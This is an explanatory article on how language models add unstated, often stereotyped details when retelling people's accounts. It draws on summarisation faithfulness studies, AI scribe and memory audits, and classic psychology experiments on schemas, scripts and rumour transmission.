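# Stereotyped details that language models add when they retell people's accounts

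## What it means to add a detail nobody supplied

People often use large language models, which are computer programs that write text in response to text, to retell things, such as by summarising a complaint or turning a recorded conversation into notes. Sometimes the retelling contains a detail that the person never gave. Psychologists have known since Frederic Bartlett's experiments of the 1930s that people who retell a story also tend to add what usually happens in stories of that sort. A newer question is whether language models do the same, and whether the details they add follow stereotypes.

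Suppose someone writes this:

> A man stopped me outside the station last night and told me to hand over my phone. I gave it to him and ran home.

And suppose a model, given a request for a short version in the third person, produces this:

> Last night a young man with a knife stopped someone outside the station and demanded their phone, which he wanted to sell for drug money. The victim handed it over and ran home.

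Both texts are invented. The retelling fills three things that the teller left open:

| Left open by the teller | Filled in the retelling |
|---|---|
| Whether the man was armed | He had a knife |
| How old he was | He was young |
| Why he wanted the phone | To sell it for drug money |

The teller supplied none of these three details, though they don't contradict the original and might all be true. Someone who has only the retelling cannot tell that the phone came from the teller and the knife did not, so a police officer working from it will look for an armed man.

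### The terms

An *account* is what a person said or wrote about something that happened to them or that they saw. A *gap* is a detail the account leaves open, such as whether the man was armed. An *addition* is a detail in the retelling that the account neither states nor implies. For example, if the teller says they handed over their phone, writing that they had a phone with them is not an addition, because the account implies it.

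Every account leaves out some details. The station account also leaves out the man's race, whether he was alone, and whether the teller is a man or a woman. The invented retelling happens not to add any of these.

A *schema* is a person's general knowledge of how a kind of thing or event usually is. Most people's schema for a railway station includes platforms, even when nobody mentions them. A *script* is a schema for a routine sequence of events, such as sitting down, ordering, eating and paying at a restaurant. Many people's script for a robbery includes a weapon. A *stereotype* is a schema about a group of people, whether accurate or not. Even if crime statistics showed that most phone robbers are young, "young" would still be an addition to the station account, because the statistics describe robbers in general, not the one man the teller described.

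*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a retelling contains only what its source supports, whether or not the rest is true. If the police later arrest the man and find a knife on him, the retelling was right about the knife but is still unfaithful to the account. Researchers do not always distinguish faithfulness from truth. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define faithfulness as agreement with "the ground truth or source material", which covers both, though they note that one can check a summary against its source without knowing the facts. "Hallucination", the usual word for a model's false or unsupported output, is even looser. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates three standards by which researchers call an output incorrect (a source, the facts of the world, an instruction)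 and treats plausibility as a further dimension. The source does not support the knife, but the detail is highly plausible and may be true.

### What a model does when it retells

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. When someone pastes in the station account with the words "Summarise this", the model uses both the account and the instruction to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the summary is complete.

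So the model generates the phone and the knife by the same basic procedure, which doesn't label whether a word came from the account or from what the model learned in training.

Models can settle on a word well before they write it, so we can't conclude that a model adds a knife to a retelling just because "knife" often follows "a man with a". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company's model Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the researchers could already find the concept "rabbit" active inside it. When they suppressed that concept, the line ended in "habit" instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that writing one word at a time explains very little in any case, since human speakers also produce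 one word at a time. They blame how developers train and test models, which rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance. In one of their examples, they asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. This was a factual question rather than a retelling, but here too the model filled a gap with a specific detail when it was free to leave the gap open.

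A person who retells a story a week later has forgotten part of it and fills in what they expect, whereas a model summarising two sentences still has both in its input. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used a classic memory test in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "dream" and "snore", and later report having seen "sleep", which was never on the list. The larger models in the study did not make this mistake. Word lists are very different from accounts of a robbery, but the result suggests that when a model adds a knife to such an account, forgetting is probably not the reason.

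### Where models retell people's accounts

Police departments from San Francisco to Georgia are trying out software that turns audio from officers' body cameras into a written narrative, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). In medicine, "ambient scribes" listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the British charity CARE, reports that 98% of general practitioners have access to AI transcription through one health platform, though this doesn't mean they all use it. Social workers have taken up similar tools quickly. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, describes one that 85 local authorities used in 2025. She adds that some social workers use only the transcript, while others also use the summary.

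A transcription program that mishears a word makes an error about sounds, whereas summarizing involves choosing, compressing and rewording, each of which can add a detail that nobody spoke. Durham University reports that three authors, in a viewpoint article in *The Lancet*, compare the ambient scribe to "another clinician in the room" who makes selections and brings in assumptions, and reject the comparison with a stenographer.

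Some of the additions in medical notes look very much like script-filling. *Beyond human ears*, a discussion of the risks of AI scribes, lists notes that record examinations that never took place. Examinations are a usual part of a doctor's visit. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, where clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records, one AI-written summary attributed a higher dose of diabetes medication to "worsening control" of the disease. According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and the repeat blood test had not yet happened. The summary replaced the recorded reason with a more usual one, so strictly it contradicted the source rather than filling a gap. It still resembles the drug money example, because both attach a standard reason to an act.

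A less visible kind of retelling takes place inside chatbots themselves. Several now store short notes about a user, called memories, and draw on them in later conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, obtained 2,050 such notes from people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. In 96% of cases the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything. They then had another model, GPT-4o, judge each note against everything the user had written:

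| Judgement | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

One user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored the note "User likes Nirvana." The note reuses nearly all the important words but turns a comparison into a preference. The paper's finding that 84% of the material is "directly grounded" in what users wrote therefore deserves some caution, because it measures shared words. The 4% figure may be too high, because some users had uploaded files that the judging model could not see, and a note drawn from such a file would look unsupported.

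Instructions can also push a model towards detail. In *Tailored to you* (2026), the researchers' prompt for writing memories asked for information "as granular as possible" and preferred "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" to a plain liking for fondue. This asks for precision if the user has described those childhood memories, but invites the model to add them if the user has mentioned only fondue. The study does not report how often the model made such additions.

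### Three questions that are easy to confuse

1. Does the model add details at all?
2. Are the added details the typical ones, the ones a schema or script would supply?
3. Do the added details follow stereotypes about groups of people?

Answering yes to one of these questions settles little about the others. It is well established that models add details, but how often they do so depends heavily on the task and on who is counting. In clinical notes the rate can be low. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found that 1.47% contained material with no basis in the original. The clinicians judged 44% of those errors serious enough to affect a patient's care. Omissions were more frequent, at 3.45%.

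Error counts like these don't measure how typical the errors are. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) comes closer to doing so. In its analysis of 13,960 wrong answers to factual questions, a judging model rated 80.9% plausible. But "plausible" meant only that the answer was the right kind of thing, such as "fashion designer" for someone's occupation, whether or not it was a common one. The models were also answering from general knowledge, which differs from retelling a text they have been given.

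Identifying a stereotype requires comparing retellings. If the station account had included the man's name, one could vary the name and count how often models add a knife. If they add it equally often whatever the name, the knife comes from a general script for robberies. If they add it more often when the name suggests one ethnic group, a stereotype about that group also contributes. A single retelling can't show which is the case, however offensive it seems. "Young" needs a different test because age itself defines a group. Here the inference goes from the deed to the kind of person who supposedly does it, so one would have to vary the deed and see whether the man's age changes.

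A retelling can also be biased without adding anything. If a model summarises two care records that differ only in the patient's gender and gives more space to the man's illness than to the woman's, the summaries are biased even though every sentence may be faithful to the records.

### Why a likely detail is harder to catch than an absurd one

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, received a draft report in which an officer turned into a frog. According to Axios, the officer's body camera had picked up a Disney film playing in the background, and the software had worked the dialogue into the narrative. An officer quoted in the AI Incident Database, who seems to be describing the same draft though he names a different film, recalled thinking that it "really looks like an officer wrote it" until he reached the frog. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the software might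 have added a knife, which is believable enough that he might not have noticed the error.

Readers mostly rely on intuition to spot invented details. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), more than half of those who had encountered hallucinations said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content. A well-written sentence about an added knife has no such defect. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that most students relied on intuition, and suggests that they may catch what contradicts their expectations and accept what agrees with them. The study did not measure this, but it seems almost unavoidable for readers without access to the source, because a detail from the script is by definition what they would have guessed.

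The person who gave an account is best placed to notice a detail that a model has added. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* has a model shorten and rearrange texts that the participant wrote, and considers this fairly safe, with some reason. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, the researcher Sam Illingworth (2026) recounts how Claude summarised his study of poetry workshops and reported that poetry improves memory by 27%. He noticed the error because he had written the study, which had not looked at memory. But the victim of a robbery may never see the police report, and a patient may never read the medical note. Even people with first-hand knowledge can be misled. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, found that a misleading AI summary made people who had watched a video remember it less accurately.

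Stories about errors people caught are therefore a poor guide to the errors that exist. The social workers who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute had caught false reports of suicidal thoughts. Such errors are alarming, but a social worker would probably remember whether a client had mentioned suicidal thoughts. Parker suspects that a slight but steady gender bias in summaries would be harder for social workers to spot.

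### Where the evidence has to come from

To answer all three questions, an experiment would have to give models many accounts with known gaps, record every addition, compare the additions with what people expect of such events, and repeat the test with the group changed. Few studies come close, so one has to piece together evidence from work done for other purposes.

Memory science has the best account of which details are typically added, but it studies people rather than language models. Research on summarisation has methods for checking a text against its source, but these usually flag a detail as unsupported without recording whether it is one that people would expect. Audits of particular systems, such as the one by Dash and colleagues, examine what deployed products do with real users' words. Test sets are beginning to do something similar under controlled conditions. *HaluMem* (2025)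 checks separately for errors when a system first extracts a memory, when it updates one, and when it answers from what it has stored. Such work can locate the step at which an unsupported detail entered, but somebody still has to go back through the errors to identify which details were stereotyped.

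## Stated, implied, likely and invented details

Anyone who checks a retelling sentence by sentence needs a rule for deciding what the account supports. Researchers usually base the rule on *entailment*. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. The station account entails that the teller had a phone with them, but not that the man was a stranger, because the account could be true even if the teller had recognised him.

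Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, based a full set of grades on this idea. Let D be the source document, s a sentence in the retelling, and E outside knowledge (facts about the world that D does not contain). D ⊨ s means that D entails s, D ⊭ s means that it doesn't, ¬s is the denial of s, and D ∪ E combines the document with outside knowledge.

| Grade | Condition | Example for the station account |
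|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and D has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in s | A man told the teller to hand over their phone |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but D lacks an equivalent for some part of s | The teller had a phone with them |
| Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | It happened in London (if the account had named Piccadilly Circus station) |
| Fabricated | D ∪ E ⊭ s, and D ⊭ ¬s | The man had a knife |
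| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The teller kept the phone |

In the paper's example of an out-dependent sentence, an article reported that Jack Nicklaus had collected six green jackets, and a model's summary credited him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The summary is correct, but only a reader who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket can confirm it from the article. The paper has two further labels, one for sentences that state no fact and one for sentences whose grade depends on how one reads them.

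Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of the language from E, and they count what people convey by their wording in context as part of that knowledge. This makes some details hard to classify. The station account mentions no threat, yet most readers of "told me to hand over my phone" will understand that a robbery took place. Whether the account implies "a man robbed the teller" depends on how much of that understanding comes from knowing English and how much from knowing about street crime, and two careful annotators could disagree.

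### Why the knife counts as fabricated

E may well contain the fact that many street robbers carry knives. Together with the account, this makes it more likely that the man had a knife, but entailment requires certainty. D and E would entail that he had one only if E contained a rule without exceptions or a fact about this particular man, such as a record of his arrest.

The knife therefore gets the same grade as a horse would if the retelling had put the man on horseback. The knife is far more probable than the horse given D and E, and readers would believe it far more easily, but the grades don't distinguish between probabilities below 1.

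The out-dependent grade is little help here. Annotators in the study had to cite a reliable web page for each sentence they graded this way, which is easy for a golf tournament but usually impossible for what happened to a private person outside a station. In accounts of private events, annotators will grade nearly every unsupported detail about the event as fabricated, whether it is typical or bizarre. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), which tests answers about places against a written brief, has the same problem. Its scheme has a separate category for correct or "reasonably defensible" outside knowledge, but groups unverifiable claims with false ones.

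*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes likelihood into account. It calls an addition "benign" if the source clearly doesn't support it but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, so that a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. An addition is "questionable" if people would disagree about whether it is a hallucination, and "unwanted" if it is a clear hallucination and not benign.

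The benign label is risky for stereotyped details because it depends on the reader's reaction. To someone whose script for a robbery includes a weapon, the knife may seem like common sense. Annotators would more readily excuse an addition the more widely shared the stereotype behind it is. *FaithBench* did not test this, but its annotators struggled with plausible errors. One summary said the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one, but the record in the article was for five holes-in-one by all players on one day. Of the four annotators, one had called the sentence benign and two questionable. Ding and colleagues regraded it as fabricated.

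The agreement figures show the same pattern. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Bao and colleagues report 0.75 for the clear classes, consistent and unwanted. Agreement fell to 0.58 when they grouped benign with consistent and kept questionable as a separate class. Both figures are from after the annotators discussed their differences; before that, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

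### The older division into intrinsic and extrinsic

An earlier paper, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), classifies hallucinations by where the unsupported material came from. A hallucination is *intrinsic* if it misuses material from the source and *extrinsic* if it brings in material from outside. One source article named Sadiq Khan as a candidate for mayor of London. A summary that called him the "former London mayor" contained an intrinsic hallucination, while giving his rival Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel was extrinsic. The knife in the station example is also extrinsic.

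Maynez and colleagues had annotators examine five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by models and one by a journalist. More than 70% of the models' summaries contained a hallucination. Most hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning that they added information that was not in the article, and over 90% of these were also false. The journalists' sentences were no more faithful, as 77% contained something that the article did not support. These sentences had originally introduced the articles and often gave facts that the text below did not repeat. Maynez and colleagues concluded that a summary may draw on background knowledge as long as the result is true. They also found that an automatic entailment test matched the annotators' judgements of faithfulness better than measures of shared wording did, though the match was only moderate.

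Those models are long obsolete, and the mix of errors has changed. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 unsupported statements from news summaries by the better models among the 14 tested. Only 17 introduced an outside fact, and 11 of those came from one small model, OLMo 7B. When models simplified texts instead, 49 of 100 unsupported statements involved an insertion. These figures are proportions of the unsupported statements and don't measure how often a summary contains one.

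A detail can count as "fabricated" without being "extrinsic". The sentence about Villegas and the record uses only material from the article, so it is intrinsic under the 2020 definition. Ding and colleagues grade it as fabricated because the article neither supports nor contradicts it. A high fabrication rate in their results therefore doesn't mean that models added that much material from outside the article.

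### How often models go beyond the source

Ding and colleagues built their test set, VeriGray, from documents and summaries in *FaithBench* and new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Two annotators graded all 2,044 sentences in the 412 summaries. The document supported 74% of the sentences, 61% explicitly and 13% implicitly. About 12% were fabricated, and about 9% were out-dependent, although the prompt for the new summaries had told the models to use only the text provided.

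GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, fabricated or contradicted something in about 6% of its sentences. Another 16% were out-dependent, meaning they drew on outside knowledge, or, much more rarely, ambiguous. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of unfaithful sentences, 3%, and the small Qwen3-8B the highest, 32%. These rates may be higher than in everyday use, because *FaithBench* selected passages whose summaries automatic detectors disagreed about.

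Conversations are closer to people's accounts than news articles are. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked summaries that Llama-3.3-70B wrote of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They found at least one hallucination in 70% of the summaries. That figure covers much more than additions, including events told in the wrong order and words that changed the meaning. One of the error labels covers reasons that a summary adds for what a speaker said. The paper illustrates it with an invented summary in which someone asks for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry", which is the same kind of addition as the drug money. In the real summaries, additions tended to come at the end, where the model often added a comment of its own.

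Another label covers assumptions about who a speaker is, such as calling someone "she" when the conversation doesn't reveal their gender. No summary in the set had this error. Ramnath and colleagues suspect this is partly because the speakers were called only "Human" and "Assistant", and they report seeing the error in other dialogue collections. Its absence here is therefore weak evidence that models avoid it when accounts contain names.

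They also found that 21% of the summaries presented a speaker's claim as fact. Ding and colleagues don't count this as an error when the source of a quotation is clear. The difference matters for the station account, because a third party can be certain from it only that the teller says a man took the phone.

The pattern is similar in medical material, though the evidence is limited. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical-trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The summaries scored lowest on unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55. Summaries for patients scored slightly lower on this aspect than those for other readers. The researchers expected this because plain language requires more rewording and inference.

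Some published rates are probably too low. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found that people asked for one verdict on a whole summary tend to call it faithful if most of its sentences are. In one widely used collection, 14% of the summaries that people had judged faithful contained a sentence that five automated judges all rejected. An annotator reviewed 27 such sentences and found 24 unfaithful. People could therefore easily pass a short summary of a robbery that is accurate except for an added knife.

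### "Their son Johnny"

The study closest to the question of likely details is *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024), which examines summaries of everyday conversations. In one conversation, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late. She asks, "What about Johnny?" Greg asks her to pick him up, but she has to work late too and reminds Greg that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary refers to "their son Johnny", although nobody in the conversation calls Johnny their son.

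The researchers named this kind of error *circumstantial inference*, meaning a plausible detail inferred from hints in the source but not stated there. Two linguists marked every unsupported or distorted phrase in summaries by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B. One of the researchers, also a linguist, then sorted the errors by type and did the same for BART, an older model trained specifically to summarise.

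About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency, whereas earlier work had found inconsistencies in fewer than 5% of GPT-3's news summaries. Circumstantial inference made up roughly 38% of the errors by the two newer models and 1% of BART's, and the newer models seem to have inferred more. Part of this increase may be due to the newer models making fewer errors of logic, which accounted for more than half of BART's errors. But the whole increase is hard to explain this way, since GPT-4 had only somewhat fewer faulty summaries than BART.

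Automatic detectors performed poorly on the newer models' summaries. Four older detectors scored between 40% and 50%, where guessing would give 50%. ChatGPT, given a simple instruction to judge consistency, scored about 60%, compared with 73% on the older models' summaries. Ferracane and colleagues then gave it a separate prompt for each type of error and included a definition of circumstantial inference. With a few worked examples, these prompts raised the score to 70% and clearly improved detection of circumstantial inferences, though ChatGPT still often failed to mark the right words.

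### When a retelling needs the inference

Ferracane and colleagues argue that some circumstantial inferences are reasonable, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Betsy doesn't explain to Greg who Johnny is, because Greg knows. An outsider can take the missing explanation as a clue that Johnny is close to both of them.

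However, the clue doesn't establish that Johnny is their son. The mention of kindergarten shows that he is a small child, and the talk of whose day it is suggests that Greg and Betsy share the job of collecting him. He could also be a grandson, or Greg's child from an earlier marriage. "Their son" is the most usual arrangement that fits. Another example in the paper has even less support. Peyton complains that Cameron hasn't brought a video game, and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton their daughter, which the researchers consider plausible. But Greg also calls Betsy "honey" without anyone inferring that she is his daughter. Nothing in the quoted lines shows that Peyton is a child or female.

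In the station account, Grice's principle supports adding that the man was a stranger but counts against adding a knife. "A man stopped me" suggests a stranger, because a teller who knew him would normally have said so. A teller would also normally mention a knife, since the reader would want to know about it and has no other way to find out, so the omission is weak evidence that there was no knife. The teller obeyed and then ran, which hints at fear, but a raised fist or a threatening voice would explain that fear just as well. Because frightened people also leave out important things, a careful retelling would not call the man unarmed either.

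A retelling sometimes needs an inference. A reader who has never heard of Johnny can't follow the quarrel without learning that he is a child who has to be collected. "A young child, Johnny" is enough, and the mention of kindergarten supports it. A more general word will often solve the problem, because the reader only needs to know what role a person or thing plays in the story. The reader can follow the robbery, for example, without any mention of a weapon.

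How much harm an error could do also matters. Ferracane and colleagues point out that inferring diabetes from a patient's talk about blood sugar is more consequential than inferring a family relationship. A clinical note can record only that the patient and the doctor discussed blood sugar. The checking prompt in *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarising clinical notes, rules out medical knowledge, plausible inference and prior assumptions, and treats the source as the only truth. Under this rule, "their son" would also be an error. The rule seems right for a medical record, where a wrong guess can affect treatment, but needlessly strict for a summary of a chat between friends.

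Wording also affects who an inference is attributed to. "Johnny, apparently their son" shows the reader that the relationship is the summarizer's guess. If the knife in "The victim told police that the man had a knife" is also a guess, the sentence wrongly attributes it to the victim. If the victim later says in court that they saw no weapon, they will seem to have changed their story.

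## How people add expected details when they retell a story

People also add weapons and motives that nobody mentioned, and psychologists have studied this for about a century. Their experiments are the best evidence about which details people add from a schema and when. Nearly all of the experiments tested people who no longer had the original in front of them, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of language models. The kinds of detail people add are more useful, because we can look for the same kinds in a model's retelling.

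### Bartlett and "The War of the Ghosts"

In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described having people in Cambridge read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and later write it down from memory. In the story, two young men go to a river to hunt seals. Warriors in a canoe invite them to join a raid, and one of the two goes along. During the fighting he hears the warriors say that he has been shot, but he feels no pain and concludes that they are ghosts. He goes home and tells people what happened. When the sun rises, something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

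Bartlett asked the same readers to write the story again after days, months and in some cases years. Their versions became shorter and more like an English story. The canoe became a boat, and the seal hunt became fishing. Some readers left out the ghosts, and some added connections between events that the original leaves unconnected. Only the connections are clearly additions. "Boat" is a vaguer word for the same thing, fishing contradicts the source, and leaving out the ghosts is an omission.

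According to Pansky, Koriat and Goldsmith (2005), Bartlett saw remembering as an active "effort after meaning", in which people use their general knowledge to construct what must have happened. He concluded that people don't replay a stored copy of what they read.

In *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002), James Ost and Alan Costall object that later writers often cite Bartlett as having shown that memory is always unreliable. Bartlett also described very exact recall, such as that of a Swazi herdsman who could list cattle from sales a year earlier, with their prices, and made almost no mistakes. Bartlett claimed that people remember by constructing, guided by what interests them, and a construction can be correct. His method also left room for errors, because he did not press his readers to be exact. Dudukovic, Marsh and Tversky note in *Telling a Story or Telling it Straight* (2004) that Gauld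 and Stephenson found in 1967 that people made more errors when their instructions did not stress strict accuracy.

### Actions that usually happen

Bartlett mostly gave examples rather than counts, and he did not separately measure what his readers expected. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) reported counts and measured expectations separately. They first asked 161 students to list about 20 usual actions for one of five routines, such as eating in a restaurant or visiting a doctor. The lists overlapped a great deal. The 33 students who described the restaurant mentioned 730 actions in total, and only four of these were mentioned by just one student.

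The researchers then wrote short stories that mentioned only some of the actions in a script. In one story, John feels bad and decides to see the doctor. He checks in with the receptionist and looks through some magazines. A nurse asks him to take off his clothes. The doctor is nice to him and prescribes some pills, and John goes home.

Eighteen students read 18 stories of this kind, then spent 20 minutes on another task. After that, they had a minute per story to write down what they remembered, word for word if possible. In a separate experiment, 45 students read the stories and later rated each test sentence from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). Some stories followed the same script, so a student who read about John at the doctor might also read about Bill at the dentist and Harry at the chiropractor.

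| Stories read from the same script | Share of recalled actions that the story had not stated | Rating of stated actions | Rating of unstated script actions | Rating of false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 31% | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 28% | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

When students read one story per script, they recalled an average of 3.0 stated actions and 0.8 unstated ones. Reading a second story from the same script raised the unstated actions to nearly a third of what they recalled, but reading one more had no further effect. The ratings followed a similar pattern, with students firmly rejecting false sentences but placing the unstated usual actions near the middle of the scale.

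Some of these intrusions are implied by the story. If John checked in with the doctor's receptionist, he must have arrived at the office. But the test also contained the sentence "The nurse checked John's blood pressure and weight", which the story neither states nor implies. Students who had read one story from the script gave such sentences an average rating of 2.73, while those who had read two or three gave them 4.73. The dentist story mentioned X-rays, not blood pressure, so students seem to have carried over the general idea that an assistant does some tests before the doctor comes in. Bower and colleagues warn that they had not balanced their materials for this comparison. AI scribes have made the same type of error by writing examinations that never took place into medical notes.

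### Why a character acted

Scripts often include a motive, such as hunger for going to a restaurant. Owens, Bower and Black (1979), in *The "soap opera" effect in story recall*, tested what happens when readers have a more interesting motive in mind. They wrote five dull episodes in which a woman called Nancy makes coffee, sees a doctor, buys milk, attends a lecture and goes to a party. Some students first read three more lines, in which Nancy has woken up feeling sick again and wonders if she is pregnant, doesn't know how to tell the professor she has been seeing, and also has money problems.

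In the main experiment, 17 students read the text and recalled it the next day. Those who knew about Nancy's worry added an average of 15.2 new statements, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. The researchers then gave everyone the titles of the episodes as reminders. This helped the second group recall much more, and the average totals for new statements rose to 17.6 in the first group and 8.9 in the second. In an earlier experiment with 20 students and a delay of half an hour, the averages were 17.3 and 8.0.

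About half the additions by students who knew of the worry came from ordinary scripts, such as paying for the milk "at the check-out counter". The other half concerned the pregnancy. The text said only that the nurse "went through the usual procedures", which some students recalled as "pregnancy tests". The doctor's remark that his expectations had been confirmed became "Your fears have been confirmed." In the text, Nancy left the party after a while, and some students added that she "felt depressed". These additions about the pregnancy resemble the drug money in the station example.

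The students had already filled gaps in the three introductory lines by assuming that Nancy was unmarried and the pregnancy unwelcome. Neither detail is in the lines. Owens and colleagues point out that the lines would also fit a happily married woman who has to cancel a television interview she was filming with a professor.

After the recall test, all participants rated whether sentences had appeared in the text, on a scale from 1 (certain they had) to 7 (certain they had not). Bower and colleagues used the reverse scale.

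| Type of sentence | Students who knew of the worry | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Really in the text | 3.97 | 2.47 |
| Not in the text, fits the worry | 3.07 | 6.43 |
| Not in the text, usual for the episode | 2.94 | 3.00 |
| Not in the text, does not fit the worry | 5.69 | 4.63 |
| Clearly false | 5.30 | 5.67 |

Students who knew of the worry were more confident that they had read the invented sentences about it than the real ones. Both groups also thought they had read ordinary script sentences that weren't in the story, such as one about Nancy reading a magazine in the waiting room. Knowing of the worry therefore added new false details without replacing the usual ones.

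The groups were small, and their instructions also differed. Only the students who read about Nancy's problem were told to use the character to make the episodes "seem more like a story", and this may have caused some of their extra additions.

### Weapons in a robbery

The additions in Nancy's story did no harm, but similar ones could matter a great deal in a criminal case. Holst and Pezdek (1992) collected people's scripts for typical robberies, then tested how well people remembered testimony from a mock trial. Viljoen (2010), in *The effect of cognitive schema on eyewitness memory*, reports their conclusion that people draw on the typical script when they recall the testimony and mix in information that nobody presented. Their study is closer to retelling an account than most eyewitness research is, because the participants knew about the crime only from a witness's testimony. Viljoen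 also describes a 1998 study by Greenberg, Westcott and Bailey, who found more recognition errors for information central to the robbery schema than for peripheral information.

Tuckey and Brewer (2003), in *How schemas affect eyewitness memory over repeated retrieval attempts*, followed witnesses over a longer period. According to Viljoen, 234 students first answered a questionnaire about what happens in a bank robbery, and the schema included every feature that at least a quarter of them chose. A robber with a firearm fitted the schema, a female robber contradicted it, and the colour of the floor was irrelevant to it. Then 106 participants in one experiment and 97 in another watched a film of a staged robbery and described it in two to four interviews, at intervals of three days to twelve weeks.

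The witnesses forgot the irrelevant details fastest and remembered both the details that fitted the schema and those that contradicted it. They made so few errors that contradicted the schema, such as wrongly reporting something untypical of a robbery, that Tuckey and Brewer left these errors out of the analysis. Intrusions that fitted the schema did not increase from one interview to the next. This result applies to one person describing the same event several times. It does not show what happens when a story passes from person to person, since each new listener has only the previous version to go on.

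Witnesses were also more likely to report a weapon when what they saw hinted at one. In one version of a film that Tuckey and Brewer used, a robber pointed a bag as if it contained a gun. In another, he held the bag at his side, where it clearly couldn't have been a gun. *Overview of Variables Known to Affect Eyewitness Testimony*, an Australian legal guide, reports that people who saw the pointed bag were more likely to say they had seen a gun. The gun is a circumstantial inference, because the gesture hints at it. Tuckey and Brewer (2002), *The influence of schemas, stimulus ambiguity, and interview schedule on eyewitness memory*, found that ambiguity led witnesses to report more false details that fit their expectations and to give fewer correct answers. A retelling of the station account might be more likely to gain a knife if the teller had written that the man kept one hand in his pocket.

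### The razor that changed hands

The most famous result about race comes from Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who studied rumours during the Second World War. Their paper *The Basic Psychology of Rumor* (1945, reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, 1960) describes transmission chains, in which each participant retells the previous participant's version. The experimenters projected a picture that none of the participants saw. Someone looking at it described about twenty details to the first participant, who told the second, and so on until six or seven people had heard the story.

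One picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with this picture, the final report put the razor in the Black man's hand. Several of these reports also said he was brandishing it or threatening the white man with it. This change contradicts the picture, so it is a distortion rather than a detail added to fill a gap.

Other pictures produced clearer additions. One participant heard a muddled description of a scene in a subway car and decided that there must have been "an accident". People further down the chain accepted this explanation and emphasized it more. People retelling a battle scene added a chaplain and several deaths. Each of these details suited the theme of its picture, and according to the paper, no one ever added apple pies or ballet dancers.

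"More than half" refers to chains, not to people. If each of the six participants in a chain has the same probability *p* of moving the razor to the Black man, and nobody moves it back, it ends up in his hand in 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶ of the chains. That equals half the chains when *p* is about 0.11, or one in nine. The probability may have varied between participants in the study, and the paper doesn't report how many chains used this picture or where in each chain the razor moved.

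Allport and Postman wrote that hatred or fear might explain some of the changes, but that people without any bias against Black people could also make them by following a common stereotype. Black participants almost always avoided mentioning race. One heard about a Black man in a zoot suit, a flamboyant style of the time, and described him to the next person as a man in a zoot suit who was "possibly" Black.

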